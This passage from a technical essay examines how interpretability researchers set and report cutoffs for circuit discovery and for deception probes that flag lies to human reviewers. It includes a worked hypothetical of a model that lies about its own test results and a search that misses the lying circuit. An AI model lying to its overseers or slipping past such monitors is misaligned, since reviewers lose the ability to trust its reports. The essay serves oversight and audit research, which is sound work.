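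Activation patching provides better evidence that the selected parts matter. Parekh took the activations of the consensus circuit's nodes from a prompt with a different answer, inserted them into the original run, and measured how far the output moved towards that other answer. Over 20 prompts, the average shift was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for an equal number of random nodes and 1.6 for nodes with similar influence. Patching every node in the union gave 34.2. But the appendix lists the same 17.8-point difference between consensus nodes and those with similar influence under a three-setting analysis. The test therefore seems to have used the nested family and, if so, it supports strict pruning more than it supports consensus.

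Both models have only one to two billion parameters. The earlier experiments used short factual prompts, and the ICML version adds 50 reasoning tasks in arithmetic, common sense and science. More fundamentally, the score describes only the settings someone chose to include. When Parekh swapped the three nested settings for another three, the consensus grew from 625 edges to 887. CIRCUS adapts stability selection, a statistical method that resamples data and can limit the rate of false selections under certain assumptions. Parekh notes that a hand-chosen set of pruning settings does not meet those assumptions, so s(e) has no such guarantee.

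### Guarantees when the data change

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) keep the selection rule fixed and vary the data. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, they start with 100 prompts and delete each with 95% probability, which leaves about five. They then run an ordinary discovery method, here EAP-IG with a top-k rule, on the remaining prompts. They repeat both steps 1,000 times and count how often each edge is selected.

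They certify an edge as part of the circuit if its selection frequency is reliably above P, which is 90% on this task, and as outside the circuit if the frequency is reliably below 10%. Otherwise they abstain and leave the edge out of the circuit. Each certification must pass a statistical test that corrects for the number of edges tested, so the chance of even one wrong certification is at most 0.1%.

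The guarantee covers up to r changes to the dataset, where each change adds, removes or replaces one prompt. If d is the probability of deleting a prompt, then

r = log(1.5 − P) / log(d), rounded down

If someone replaces r of the prompts, a random subsample leaves out all r of them with probability dʳ, and the discovery method then returns the same circuit as before. An edge's frequency can therefore fall by at most 1 − dʳ. An edge that started above P stays above one half as long as P − (1 − dʳ) is at least one half, and solving for r gives the formula. With P = 0.9 and d = 0.95, r is 9.

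This argument shows only that the majority vote is stable, which is a weaker claim than the paper's theorem. After nine changes, an edge that had appeared in 90% of runs might appear in only 53%. Most runs would still select it, but an analyst who repeated the procedure on the new data would abstain and drop it, because the rule requires 90%. The argument doesn't cover edges on which the procedure first abstained, so some of them could enter the circuit. The guarantee is therefore only that no certified decision reverses, and a second analyst could still end up with a different circuit.

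The largest guarantees come from extreme settings. On the Greater-Than task, Anani and colleagues delete each prompt with a probability of 99%, which gives r = 50 for a dataset of 100 prompts. Subsamples then contain one prompt on average, and about 37% are empty, so the result also depends on how the software handles empty ones. Deleting this many prompts comes close to Li and Subramani's method of finding a separate circuit for each prompt, with P at 90%, and has the same drawbacks as any strict sharing percentage.

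Certification did remove many edges that the tasks didn't need. The certified circuit for indirect objects has 12.9% of the model's edges, compared with 30.0% for ordinary EAP-IG, and both answer every prompt correctly. For Greater-Than, the figures are 1.0% and 4.0%. Some of this gain may come from tuning, because Anani and colleagues tried nine combinations of d and P on each language task and reported the most accurate circuit, choosing the smaller one when there was a tie.

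The accuracy gains are larger on image classifiers but harder to interpret. The researchers test the circuit for "crocodile" only on pictures of crocodiles, so a circuit that made the network answer "crocodile" to everything would score 100%. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that fool standard classifiers, the certified circuits score 94% and the full model scores 7%. Circuits that score so much higher than the model are poor descriptions of how it handles those photographs.

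The certificate doesn't cover the analyst's other choices, including the discovery method, the number of edges kept in each run, the type of ablation and the output measure. It also doesn't cover rewording the whole dataset. Putting all 100 prompts into a new template counts as 100 changes, far more than r, and Wu and colleagues' agreement circuits fell into two groups according to template.

A stable circuit also isn't necessarily faithful. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) provides a different guarantee, using neural network verification to prove properties of circuits over continuous ranges of inputs. According to Anani and colleagues, the need for exact verification limits that approach to small models and datasets.

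### Cutoffs from the noise in the scores

An edge whose score changes sign from one sample of prompts to the next is a doubtful part of any circuit, even if its average score ranks highly. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, 9.1% of edges had both positive and negative scores across ten samples. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Circuit Faithfulness via Better Edge Selection*, used this to select edges in the 2025 circuit-finding competition. They drew T bootstrap datasets, scored every edge on each, and calculated an interval for its score:

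μ ± z · σ/√T

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the edge's T scores, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. An edge was kept only if its whole interval was on one side of a fixed threshold.

This interval is too narrow to represent the uncertainty from using a limited number of prompts. The standard deviation of bootstrap scores already estimates that uncertainty, and dividing it by √T shrinks it by a factor of about three when T is 10. Suppose μ and σ are both 1. The usual bootstrap interval runs from −0.96 to 2.96, so the edge's sign is uncertain. The formula above gives an interval from 0.38 to 1.62, so the edge passes a threshold of zero. Drawing more bootstrap datasets narrows the interval further without adding new prompts, so T acts as another cutoff.

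In at least one case, the choice of T could change whether an analyst concludes that the filter helps or hurts. For Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions, the CPR score, which is higher when circuits do the task well, was 1.24 without the filter, 1.39 with T = 5, 1.25 with T = 10 and 1.08 with T = 15.

Filtering with T = 10 improved CPR on the validation data for all six combinations of model and task. Together with another change to how the researchers assembled circuits, it improved CPR on the test data for four of the six. But filtering alone worsened CMD, which measures how closely circuits match the model, for four of the six on the validation data. The filter seems better suited to finding edges that help with the task than to explaining everything the model does.

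A null distribution defines noise more explicitly. It describes the scores an analyst would expect if an edge did not matter, and the analyst keeps edges whose scores would be improbable under it. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so testing each at the 5% level would admit about 1,600 even if none mattered. Controlling the family-wise error rate limits the probability of admitting even one edge that doesn't matter. The simplest way to do this is to divide 5% by the number of edges, so that each is tested at a level of about 0.00015%. A more lenient alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of admitted edges that don't matter.

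The abstract of *Global Information Thresholding for Sufficient and Necessary Circuits* (2026) describes a method of this kind. It uses one threshold for the whole network to select edges by their marginal contribution, and a second, based on a null hypothesis, to control family-wise errors. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, suggests multiple-testing methods for validating circuits as one direction for future research.

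An error rate is only as meaningful as the null distribution behind it. The usual null hypothesis is that an edge has no effect, but few edges in a trained network have an effect of exactly zero. If an edge's average effect is 2% of its standard deviation across prompts, it will probably fail a test at the 5% level on 100 prompts and pass one on 20,000. With enough data, nearly every edge passes. To prevent this, the analyst still has to choose a minimum effect size.

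A null of random connections can be just as easy to reject. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) used only the weights to measure how closely the directions each attention head writes to match the directions later heads read from. Between 70% and 89% of head pairs matched far more or far less closely than expected for randomly oriented directions. Such a test does little to identify which connections are special, because training has affected most of them. Wang therefore also fitted a null distribution to the observed scores, so that a connection has to stand out from others in the same trained model.

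The choice of null distribution can reverse a comparison. Mahale compared the flip rate of discovered circuits with that of random circuits of the same sizes. With all sizes pooled, the discovered circuits were less consistent, with a flip rate of 73.2% compared with 67.7% for the random circuits. Among circuits of equal size, the discovered circuits were more consistent, at 27.5% compared with 42.3%. Large random circuits always produce the same statement, which distorts the pooled result.

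Strict error control can also leave true edges out of a circuit. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tested discovery methods on 16 benchmark cases with known circuits. EAP-IG missed an average of 1.65 true edges per case and added 0.54 false ones, so three-quarters of its errors were omissions. Requiring consensus or abstaining on doubtful edges can reduce false additions but is likely to increase omissions.

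The same paper argues that false edges generally cause more problems in practice than missing ones. That may be right for an engineer who is about to edit every component in a circuit, but not for an auditor looking for a hidden goal.

### Cutoffs from the costs of mistakes

When a score leads directly to an action, the costs of the two kinds of mistake can determine the cutoff. Suppose a probe sends suspicious responses to a human reviewer. Let p be the probability that a response is deceptive, given its score S. Letting the response through has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. Flagging is therefore the cheaper choice when

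p / (1 − p) > C_false / C_miss

Most probe scores aren't probabilities, so the analyst has to convert them. If π is the base rate, the share of all responses that are deceptive, Bayes' theorem gives

p / (1 − p) = π / (1 − π) × L(S)

where L(S) is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common the score S is among lies than among honest responses. Combining the two expressions, the best threshold is the score at which

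L(S) = (1 − π) / π × C_false / C_miss

As an example, suppose that honest responses have scores on a bell curve with a mean of 0, lies have scores on one with a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Then L(S) = e^(2S − 2), and the best threshold is

S = 1 + ½ ln[(1 − π) / π × C_false / C_miss]

If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, a million responses contain 1,000 lies, and the results are as follows:

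| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best threshold | False positive rate | Lies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.30 | 0.05% | 96 | 480 |
| 70 | 2.33 | 1.0% | 371 | 9,900 |
| 100 | 2.15 | 1.6% | 440 | 15,700 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 15.9% | 841 | 158,600 |

In this example, the conventional 1% false positive rate is therefore right for someone who considers a miss about 70 times as bad as a false alarm. If one response in 100 were deceptive, the same threshold would be right for someone who considers a miss only about 7 times as bad. Researchers who set every probe to 1% are in effect changing their assumption about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm whenever the base rate changes, usually without saying so.

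Suppose a developer thinks a missed lie is as bad as ten false alarms, while a regulator thinks it is as bad as 1,000. The developer would choose a threshold of 3.30 and the regulator would choose 1.00. If they published only the thresholds, outsiders might assume that they disagreed about how well the probe works. If they also published their inputs, outsiders could see that they agree about the probe and disagree about the harm from a missed lie or the burden of a review. People who know nothing about probes can contribute to that debate.

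A disagreement about the base rate can move the threshold just as far, because the formula depends only on the product of the two ratios. Stating the ratios separately is still useful because better data could settle how common lies are but not fully settle how bad they are.

The same reasoning applies to flagging doubtful model outputs for a human to check, which the ICML version of *CIRCUS* proposes as a use for its consensus circuits. The paper reports a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.90. For every 100 outputs that need checking, the flag would therefore catch 90 and also mark about 25 that don't need it. Suppose a lower threshold would catch five more but add 40 needless checks. Lowering it would be worthwhile only if missing an output that needs checking were more than eight times as bad as doing a needless check.

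The inputs are often hard to obtain. Nobody knows how often a deployed model deceives its users, and L(S) has to be estimated from text similar to what the probe will monitor. An estimate of L(S) that is ten times too high distorts the threshold as much as a tenfold error in the cost ratio. The earlier lie detector results suggest that errors of this size are realistic, since a threshold meant to flag 1% of honest answers flagged up to 23% of them.

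The formula also assumes that every false alarm is equally harmful. If reviewers can read only 500 responses a day, each flag beyond that delays the others. The size of the review team may then determine the threshold more than the relative harm of false alarms and misses does.

### Which choice is easiest to defend?

A cost ratio is easiest to defend when a flag triggers a specific action, because the people affected can judge the ratio by the action's consequences. It therefore suits deception probes well. It is much less useful for deciding which edges belong to a circuit, because the harm from a wrong edge depends on what someone later does with the circuit.

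For circuits, an error level has the advantage of being testable. Researchers can run the selection method on models with known circuits and check whether it admits false edges no more often than the error level allows. If it admits them more often, the null distribution is wrong. This test requires more models with known circuits, and a method that passes on small artificial models could still fail on a large language model.

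The number of prompt changes a certificate covers is easy to understand, but it doesn't reflect how analyses usually differ. Two laboratories studying the same behaviour would probably write entirely separate prompts, a much larger change than replacing nine out of 100.

A family of settings is the hardest of the four sources of cutoffs to defend. Adding one very strict setting can shrink the consensus circuit to almost nothing, and no external standard determines whether that setting belongs in the family. The stability scores are more useful than the consensus circuit because they show which edges depend on the settings without requiring anyone to decide how much agreement is enough.

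## How should sensitivity to cutoffs be reported?

Even a derived cutoff depends on something the analyst chose, so readers need to know what results other defensible choices would have produced. Several research groups have proposed ways to report this, though some of these methods set a pass mark, which is another cutoff.

### What the proposals demand

Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating circuit discovery on at least 100 bootstrap datasets, then reporting the mean Jaccard overlap between the circuits and how much the circuit error varies. They tentatively suggest treating a circuit as stable if the mean overlap is above 0.8, and otherwise adding caveats about its structure. Researchers should also disclose when a mechanism appears only under particular settings. In Méloux and colleagues' own experiments, the mean overlap was 0.561, and only one of the eight combinations of model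 and task listed earlier, GPT-2 small on the agreement task, exceeded 0.8.

The strictness of the 0.8 bar depends on the size of the circuits. Two ten-edge circuits pass if they share nine edges (an overlap of 0.82) but fail if they share eight (0.67). Two random circuits that each contained 90% of the model's edges would pass by chance.

The recommended measure of variation in circuit error, the standard deviation divided by the mean, can also mislead. If two circuits both have a standard deviation of four percentage points, the measure is 0.05 for one that errs on an average of 80% of inputs and 0.5 for one that errs on an average of 8%. The worse circuit looks ten times as stable, so researchers need to report the mean error as well.

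Sheng and Fu propose a reporting checklist with no pass/fail standard. Researchers would state which graph they extracted and how, where they set the pruning cutoff, how they scored components and broke ties, which random baseline they used, and whether a comparison concerns heads or connections. A reader with this information could have questioned the high overlap between attention heads, which came from a fixed tie-breaking rule. But the checklist covers only the analysis that researchers ran, so a reader still wouldn't know what results another cutoff would have given.

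Mahale goes further, with a protocol for companies that file circuit evidence with a regulator. The company lists every setting that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, and publishes code that turns any circuit into a statement. It then runs the combinations and calculates

π* = n_max / N

where N is the number of specifications that produced a statement and n_max is the number that produced the most common one. The evidence is acceptable at tolerance α if π* ≥ 1 − α. The company also reports the flip rate, the share of specifications discarded at each setting, and a breakdown of any pooled figure. Mahale considered tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, and the GPT-2 small evidence, with a π* of 41.1%, failed at all three.

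If 80% of specifications agree, as a 20% tolerance allows, two chosen at random still disagree 32% to 36% of the time. This is above the 20% limit that Mahale set for this flip rate in the same study. Keeping the flip rate below 20% requires π*, the share of specifications that agree, to be about 89%.

The protocol has other gaps. It doesn't require the filed statement to be the most common one, though that is presumably the intention. Discarded specifications don't count towards N, so if half of all specifications produce no circuit and 85% of the rest agree, π* is 85% even though only 42.5% of all specifications support the statement. A company can also raise π* by making its statement vaguer. Mahale's coarsest statement, which had only two possible versions, reached 72.9%.

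Software can make some of this reporting routine. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that runs six checks on a circuit, including stability across samples of prompts, faithfulness under several types of ablation, and a comparison with random circuits of the same size. For stability, it reports both the Jaccard overlap and the rank correlation of the underlying scores, which doesn't depend on a cutoff. If the rank correlation is high but the overlap is low, the scores are probably stable and the cutoff falls where many of them are close together. If both are low, changing the cutoff is unlikely to help.

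Mechanistic Validity's *D09 — Generalization Gap*, a page from an online collection of tests for circuits, proposes a measure of sensitivity to the threshold τ:

sensitivity = (d|C| / dτ) × (τ / |C|)

Here |C| is the number of items in the circuit, so the formula gives the percentage change in size for a 1% change in τ. The page treats a value above 2 as a sign that the circuit's boundary is arbitrary. However, the value depends on how the analyst expresses the cutoff. In the acronym attribution graph described earlier, raising the share of influence kept from 80% to 90% increased the number of nodes from 55 to 137, for an average sensitivity of about 7.7. If the analyst instead expresses the cutoff as the share of influence dropped, the same change is from 20% to 10%, and the sensitivity is only 1.3 in absolute value, which is below the threshold of 2.

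The measure also tracks size instead of conclusions, and on the copying task the threshold affected the first far more than the second.

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose an open platform where researchers attach criticism, failed replications and partial results to published claims. Guidelines for auditors would develop from what proves useful there. They cite two peer-reviewed studies that gave competing explanations of the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly correct but that their methods made them impossible to compare. A sensitivity analysis within either study might not have revealed this, since each team would have varied only its own method. Lan and colleagues also warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour, and they want guidelines to set minimal requirements and exclude preferences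 that lack a strong justification. By that standard, a fixed cutoff of 0.8 would need a stronger justification than it now has.

| Proposal | Main things to report | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Méloux and colleagues | Overlap and variation in error over 100 or more resamples | Mean overlap above 0.8 (tentative) |
| Sheng and Fu | Extracted graph, threshold, tie rule, baseline, level of comparison | None |
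| Mahale | Share held by the most common statement, flip rate, discard rates | Share of at least 1 − α |
| Seth and colleagues | Six checks, including stability and random baselines | None |
| Mechanistic Validity | Loss of faithfulness on new data, sensitivity to the threshold | Loss under 5% is "robust" |
| Lan and colleagues | Public record of criticism and replications | None yet |

The most useful combination to report for a safety claim is probably Sheng and Fu's list, the result at each cutoff, and Mahale's discard rates. None of these requires a pass mark, and readers can use them to apply a stricter or more lenient standard.

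### Choosing the cutoff before seeing the result

Researchers who try many cutoffs and report the best one will overstate their result. Suppose each of 11 thresholds gives a circuit with a true faithfulness of 0.80, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.03. If the errors are independent, the best of the 11 will score about 0.85 on average. Neighbouring thresholds usually give similar circuits, so the real bias would be smaller, but the reported score would still be too high on average.

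One remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of prompts and measure faithfulness on another. The difference between the faithfulness scores on the two sets, which Mechanistic Validity calls the generalization gap, shows how much of the result depended on the original prompts. In the example, the gap would be about 0.05, which is the limit for a "robust" circuit. Testing on separate data is just as important for a probe's threshold, and the honest responses in the test set should resemble those the probe will monitor.

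The other remedy is pre-registration, in which researchers publish their cutoffs and decision rules before running the analysis. Mahale did this and also wrote two versions of the abstract in advance, one for each possible outcome. A dated log recorded every later change to the plan and whether Mahale had already seen the affected result.

Pre-registration prevents researchers from picking a cutoff to suit the result, but it doesn't make the cutoff a good one. Mahale had planned to test whether statements differed more often than the circuits' behaviour did. Across all circuits, they differed more often by 33 percentage points, and the plan required 10. Among circuits of equal size, the difference fell short of 10 points at six of the ten sizes. Mahale reported both results, which is more informative than following the plan alone or replacing it without saying so.

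### Showing where the answer changes

A curve over the plausible range of cutoffs shows whether a result is flat, changes gradually or reverses. It should include the same measurement for random circuits of each size, because larger circuits tend to reproduce more of the model's behaviour whichever edges they contain. Seth and colleagues summarise this comparison as

z = (circuit's score − mean score of random circuits) / standard deviation of the random scores

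A high z rules out a lucky selection of components, but z can also be high because the random circuits all score about equally badly. Papers should therefore report the scores themselves alongside z.

Researchers should also state the cutoff at which each conclusion changes, since one conclusion can hold across a sweep while another changes. Sheng and Fu's two rankings of training conditions agreed at all five loss budgets from 0.04 to 0.20, but both rankings changed between 0.04 and 0.08. A reader can therefore cite the agreement for the whole range, but needs to give the budget when citing either ranking.

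The direction of a result may also be more robust than its statistical significance. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, reanalysed a study of whether news outlets cover China more when their country trades more with it. All 144 specifications gave a positive estimate, but some of the 95% intervals included zero. Reporting only the number of "significant" results would have hidden the agreement on direction.

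### How a sweep can mislead

A sweep can make a sound result look fragile if it includes settings that no competent analyst would use. Linde and colleagues cite a study with 3.6 billion specifications, which a critic faulted for including mostly inferior ones. A sweep can also make a result look more robust than it is if the settings barely differ. Linde and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which an analyst removes one data point near the average from a dataset of a billion, repeats this a million times with different points, and presents the nearly identical results as evidence of robustness.

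Mahale's acceptance rule is vulnerable to both problems. If ten defensible specifications all point to early layers, adding ten poor ones, half of which point to late layers, lowers π* from 100% to 75%, and the evidence fails even at the most lenient tolerance. If there are only two defensible specifications and they disagree, adding 18 near-copies of the first raises π* from 50% to 95%, and the evidence passes at the strictest tolerance. The requirement to cite a published source for each setting limits the first problem more than the second, because a company could find citations for many similar values.

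Linde and colleagues recommend using a distinction made in earlier work on multiverse analysis. Options that are equally valid for the same question belong in one sweep. Analysts should drop options that are clearly inferior, and separately analyse options that answer different questions or when nobody knows which is better. In circuit research, sharing percentages of 45% and 55% would usually belong in the same sweep, but sufficiency and comprehensiveness would not, because they answer different questions.

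Linde and colleagues had trouble deciding whether to treat different machine-learning methods for labelling text as equivalent. They eventually did, even though some scored better on a benchmark. A circuit researcher would face the same problem with ACDC and EAP-IG. On the copying task, most EAP-IG circuits recovered little of the model's accuracy, so pooling the two methods would make the findings look fragile mainly because EAP-IG had failed. On other tasks, excluding EAP-IG would be hard to justify. Linde and colleagues suggest that independent experts review the list of specifications before anyone runs them.

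Averaging over circuits of very different sizes can also cause errors. Suppose a strict cutoff always produces small circuits in late layers, and a lenient one always produces large circuits in early layers. If the sweep contains equal numbers of each, the flip rate is about 50% overall and zero among circuits of the same size. Together, the two rates show that the answer depends only on the cutoff. Reporting only the overall rate would suggest general instability, while reporting only the same-size rate would hide the disagreement. The protocol requires a breakdown by size because Mahale found that circuit size had distorted three pooled results.

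### What a sweep costs

The ACDC experiments on the copying task used about 736 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour. Goyal and colleagues used 1,929.8 GPU-hours for their main sweep over lie detectors, plus 448.5 for runs that failed or did not contribute to the results. Most of the main sweep was repetition, since it covered only 20 combinations of sample size and detector size but ran each with 64 combinations of random seeds. A single pass through the 20 would have taken roughly 30 GPU-hours, but it would not have shown how much the results varied by chance.

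Varying only a cutoff often takes far less compute, because researchers can store the scores and apply each cutoff afterwards. This works for top-k selection, attribution-graph pruning and probe thresholds. It doesn't work for ACDC, where each deletion affects the later tests, so every new τ needs a new run. Mahale obtained 15,840 specifications from 1,320 discovery runs by combining each run with four metrics and three size thresholds. Limited compute is therefore a weak excuse for reporting a probe's recall at only one threshold, but a reasonable one for testing few values of τ in a large model.

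When a full sweep takes too much compute, researchers can start from one default and change one setting at a time. Mahale's planned grid had 18,480 specifications, and this method would have required only 26. But it misses effects that depend on combinations of settings. In Mahale's data, particular pairings of ablation type and altered prompts accounted for 78.8% of the variation in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale), while ablation type alone accounted for 4.4%.

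A random sample of specifications preserves such combinations. If Mahale had drawn 400 of the 15,840 at random, about 190 would have produced a circuit. Those 190 would be enough to estimate π* to within about seven percentage points, and so to show that π*, at 41%, is far below 80%. The sample would have needed only about 350 discovery runs. It would be less useful for finding a rare combination that reverses the conclusion.

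Linde and colleagues recommend a "mini-multiverse", a small set of the most important choices that researchers pre-register. Pre-registration is needed because deciding which choices are important gives researchers another chance to influence the result.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a developer has 400 prompts on which its model lies about its own test results. The research team ranks the model's edges, keeps the top 1% as the circuit, and requires it to recover at least 0.85 of the lying behaviour. The circuit recovers 0.62, so the developer writes in its safety report, "We found no deception circuit."

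The team then repeats the selection at other cutoffs, using the stored scores. It also measures detection power, the probability of finding a circuit that exists, by running the search on 20 models in which it has planted a mechanism for lying.

| Edges kept | Recovery | Recovery, random edges | Mean overlap, 100 resamples | Planted circuits found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 5 of 20 |
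| 1% (original) | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 9 of 20 |
| 2% | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.66 | 14 of 20 |
| 5% | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 18 of 20 |

The restated finding could read:

> We found no circuit for the lies in our test set when we kept 1% of edges and required a recovery of 0.85, both fixed in advance. With these settings we found only 9 of 20 planted circuits, so the result is weak evidence that no circuit exists. When we kept 5% of edges, a circuit passed. The result changes somewhere between 2% and 5%; at 2%, a circuit passes only if the required recovery is 0.79 or lower. The larger circuit performs far better than random edges, but its edges vary between resamples, so we make no claim about individual edges. We have not yet tested the circuit on new prompts or measured how removing it affects other abilities.

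The original sentence was true for the settings used, but a reader would probably have taken it as reassurance. If an auditor initially put the chance of a compact circuit at 20%, a search with 45% detection power that found nothing should have lowered it only to about 12%. The 45% estimate comes from just 20 planted models, so the true detection power could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 68%. Planted mechanisms may also be easier to find than one that arose in ordinary training.

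The test on new prompts is necessary because the team found the 5% circuit after trying several cutoffs. The test on other abilities would show whether the circuit is specific to deception or whether the model uses it for many tasks.

### What regulators and laboratories ask for now

The EU AI Act doesn't yet appear to require anything this specific. Mahale quotes three relevant provisions from the text as amended in July 2026. The technical documentation for a high-risk system must describe the system's general logic and assess the technical measures needed to help people interpret its outputs. People affected by certain automated decisions can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role. None of the quoted passages mentions circuits or requires anyone to report how an explanation would change under other analytic settings.

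The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), responds partly to delays in preparing technical standards. The rules for high-risk systems will now apply to the uses listed in the Act from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The Act presumes that a system that conforms to harmonised standards meets the requirements those standards cover. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one such standard, on quality management, and the European Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

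A requirement to report sensitivity could still come from the remaining standards or official guidance. ERTICO, a European partnership on transport technology, expects the Commission and its AI Office to publish simplified documentation templates during 2027 (*Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, 2026). A template could have companies report the range of cutoffs they tested and the value at which the answer changes, without endorsing any interpretability method. Mahale's protocol has a similar advantage because the regulator doesn't have to decide which settings are correct, but someone would still have to check that the company's list of settings is fair.

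Auditors have no agreed standard either. Lan and colleagues suggest one might include testing activation patching on several sets of prompts and tracking how the outcome varies, or running a method on random models to check that it finds less in them. They present these as starting points and think researchers should test an audit system in practice before anyone relies on it.

Anthropic has published parts of a cutoff sensitivity analysis in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The card states some of the cutoffs and includes one curve over steering strengths, but it omits the size of the feature shortlists, so readers can't judge how easily the search could have missed a relevant feature. Anthropic could extend the analysis by having staff review a random sample of transcripts from just below its 99th-percentile cutoff and reporting how many they found concerning.
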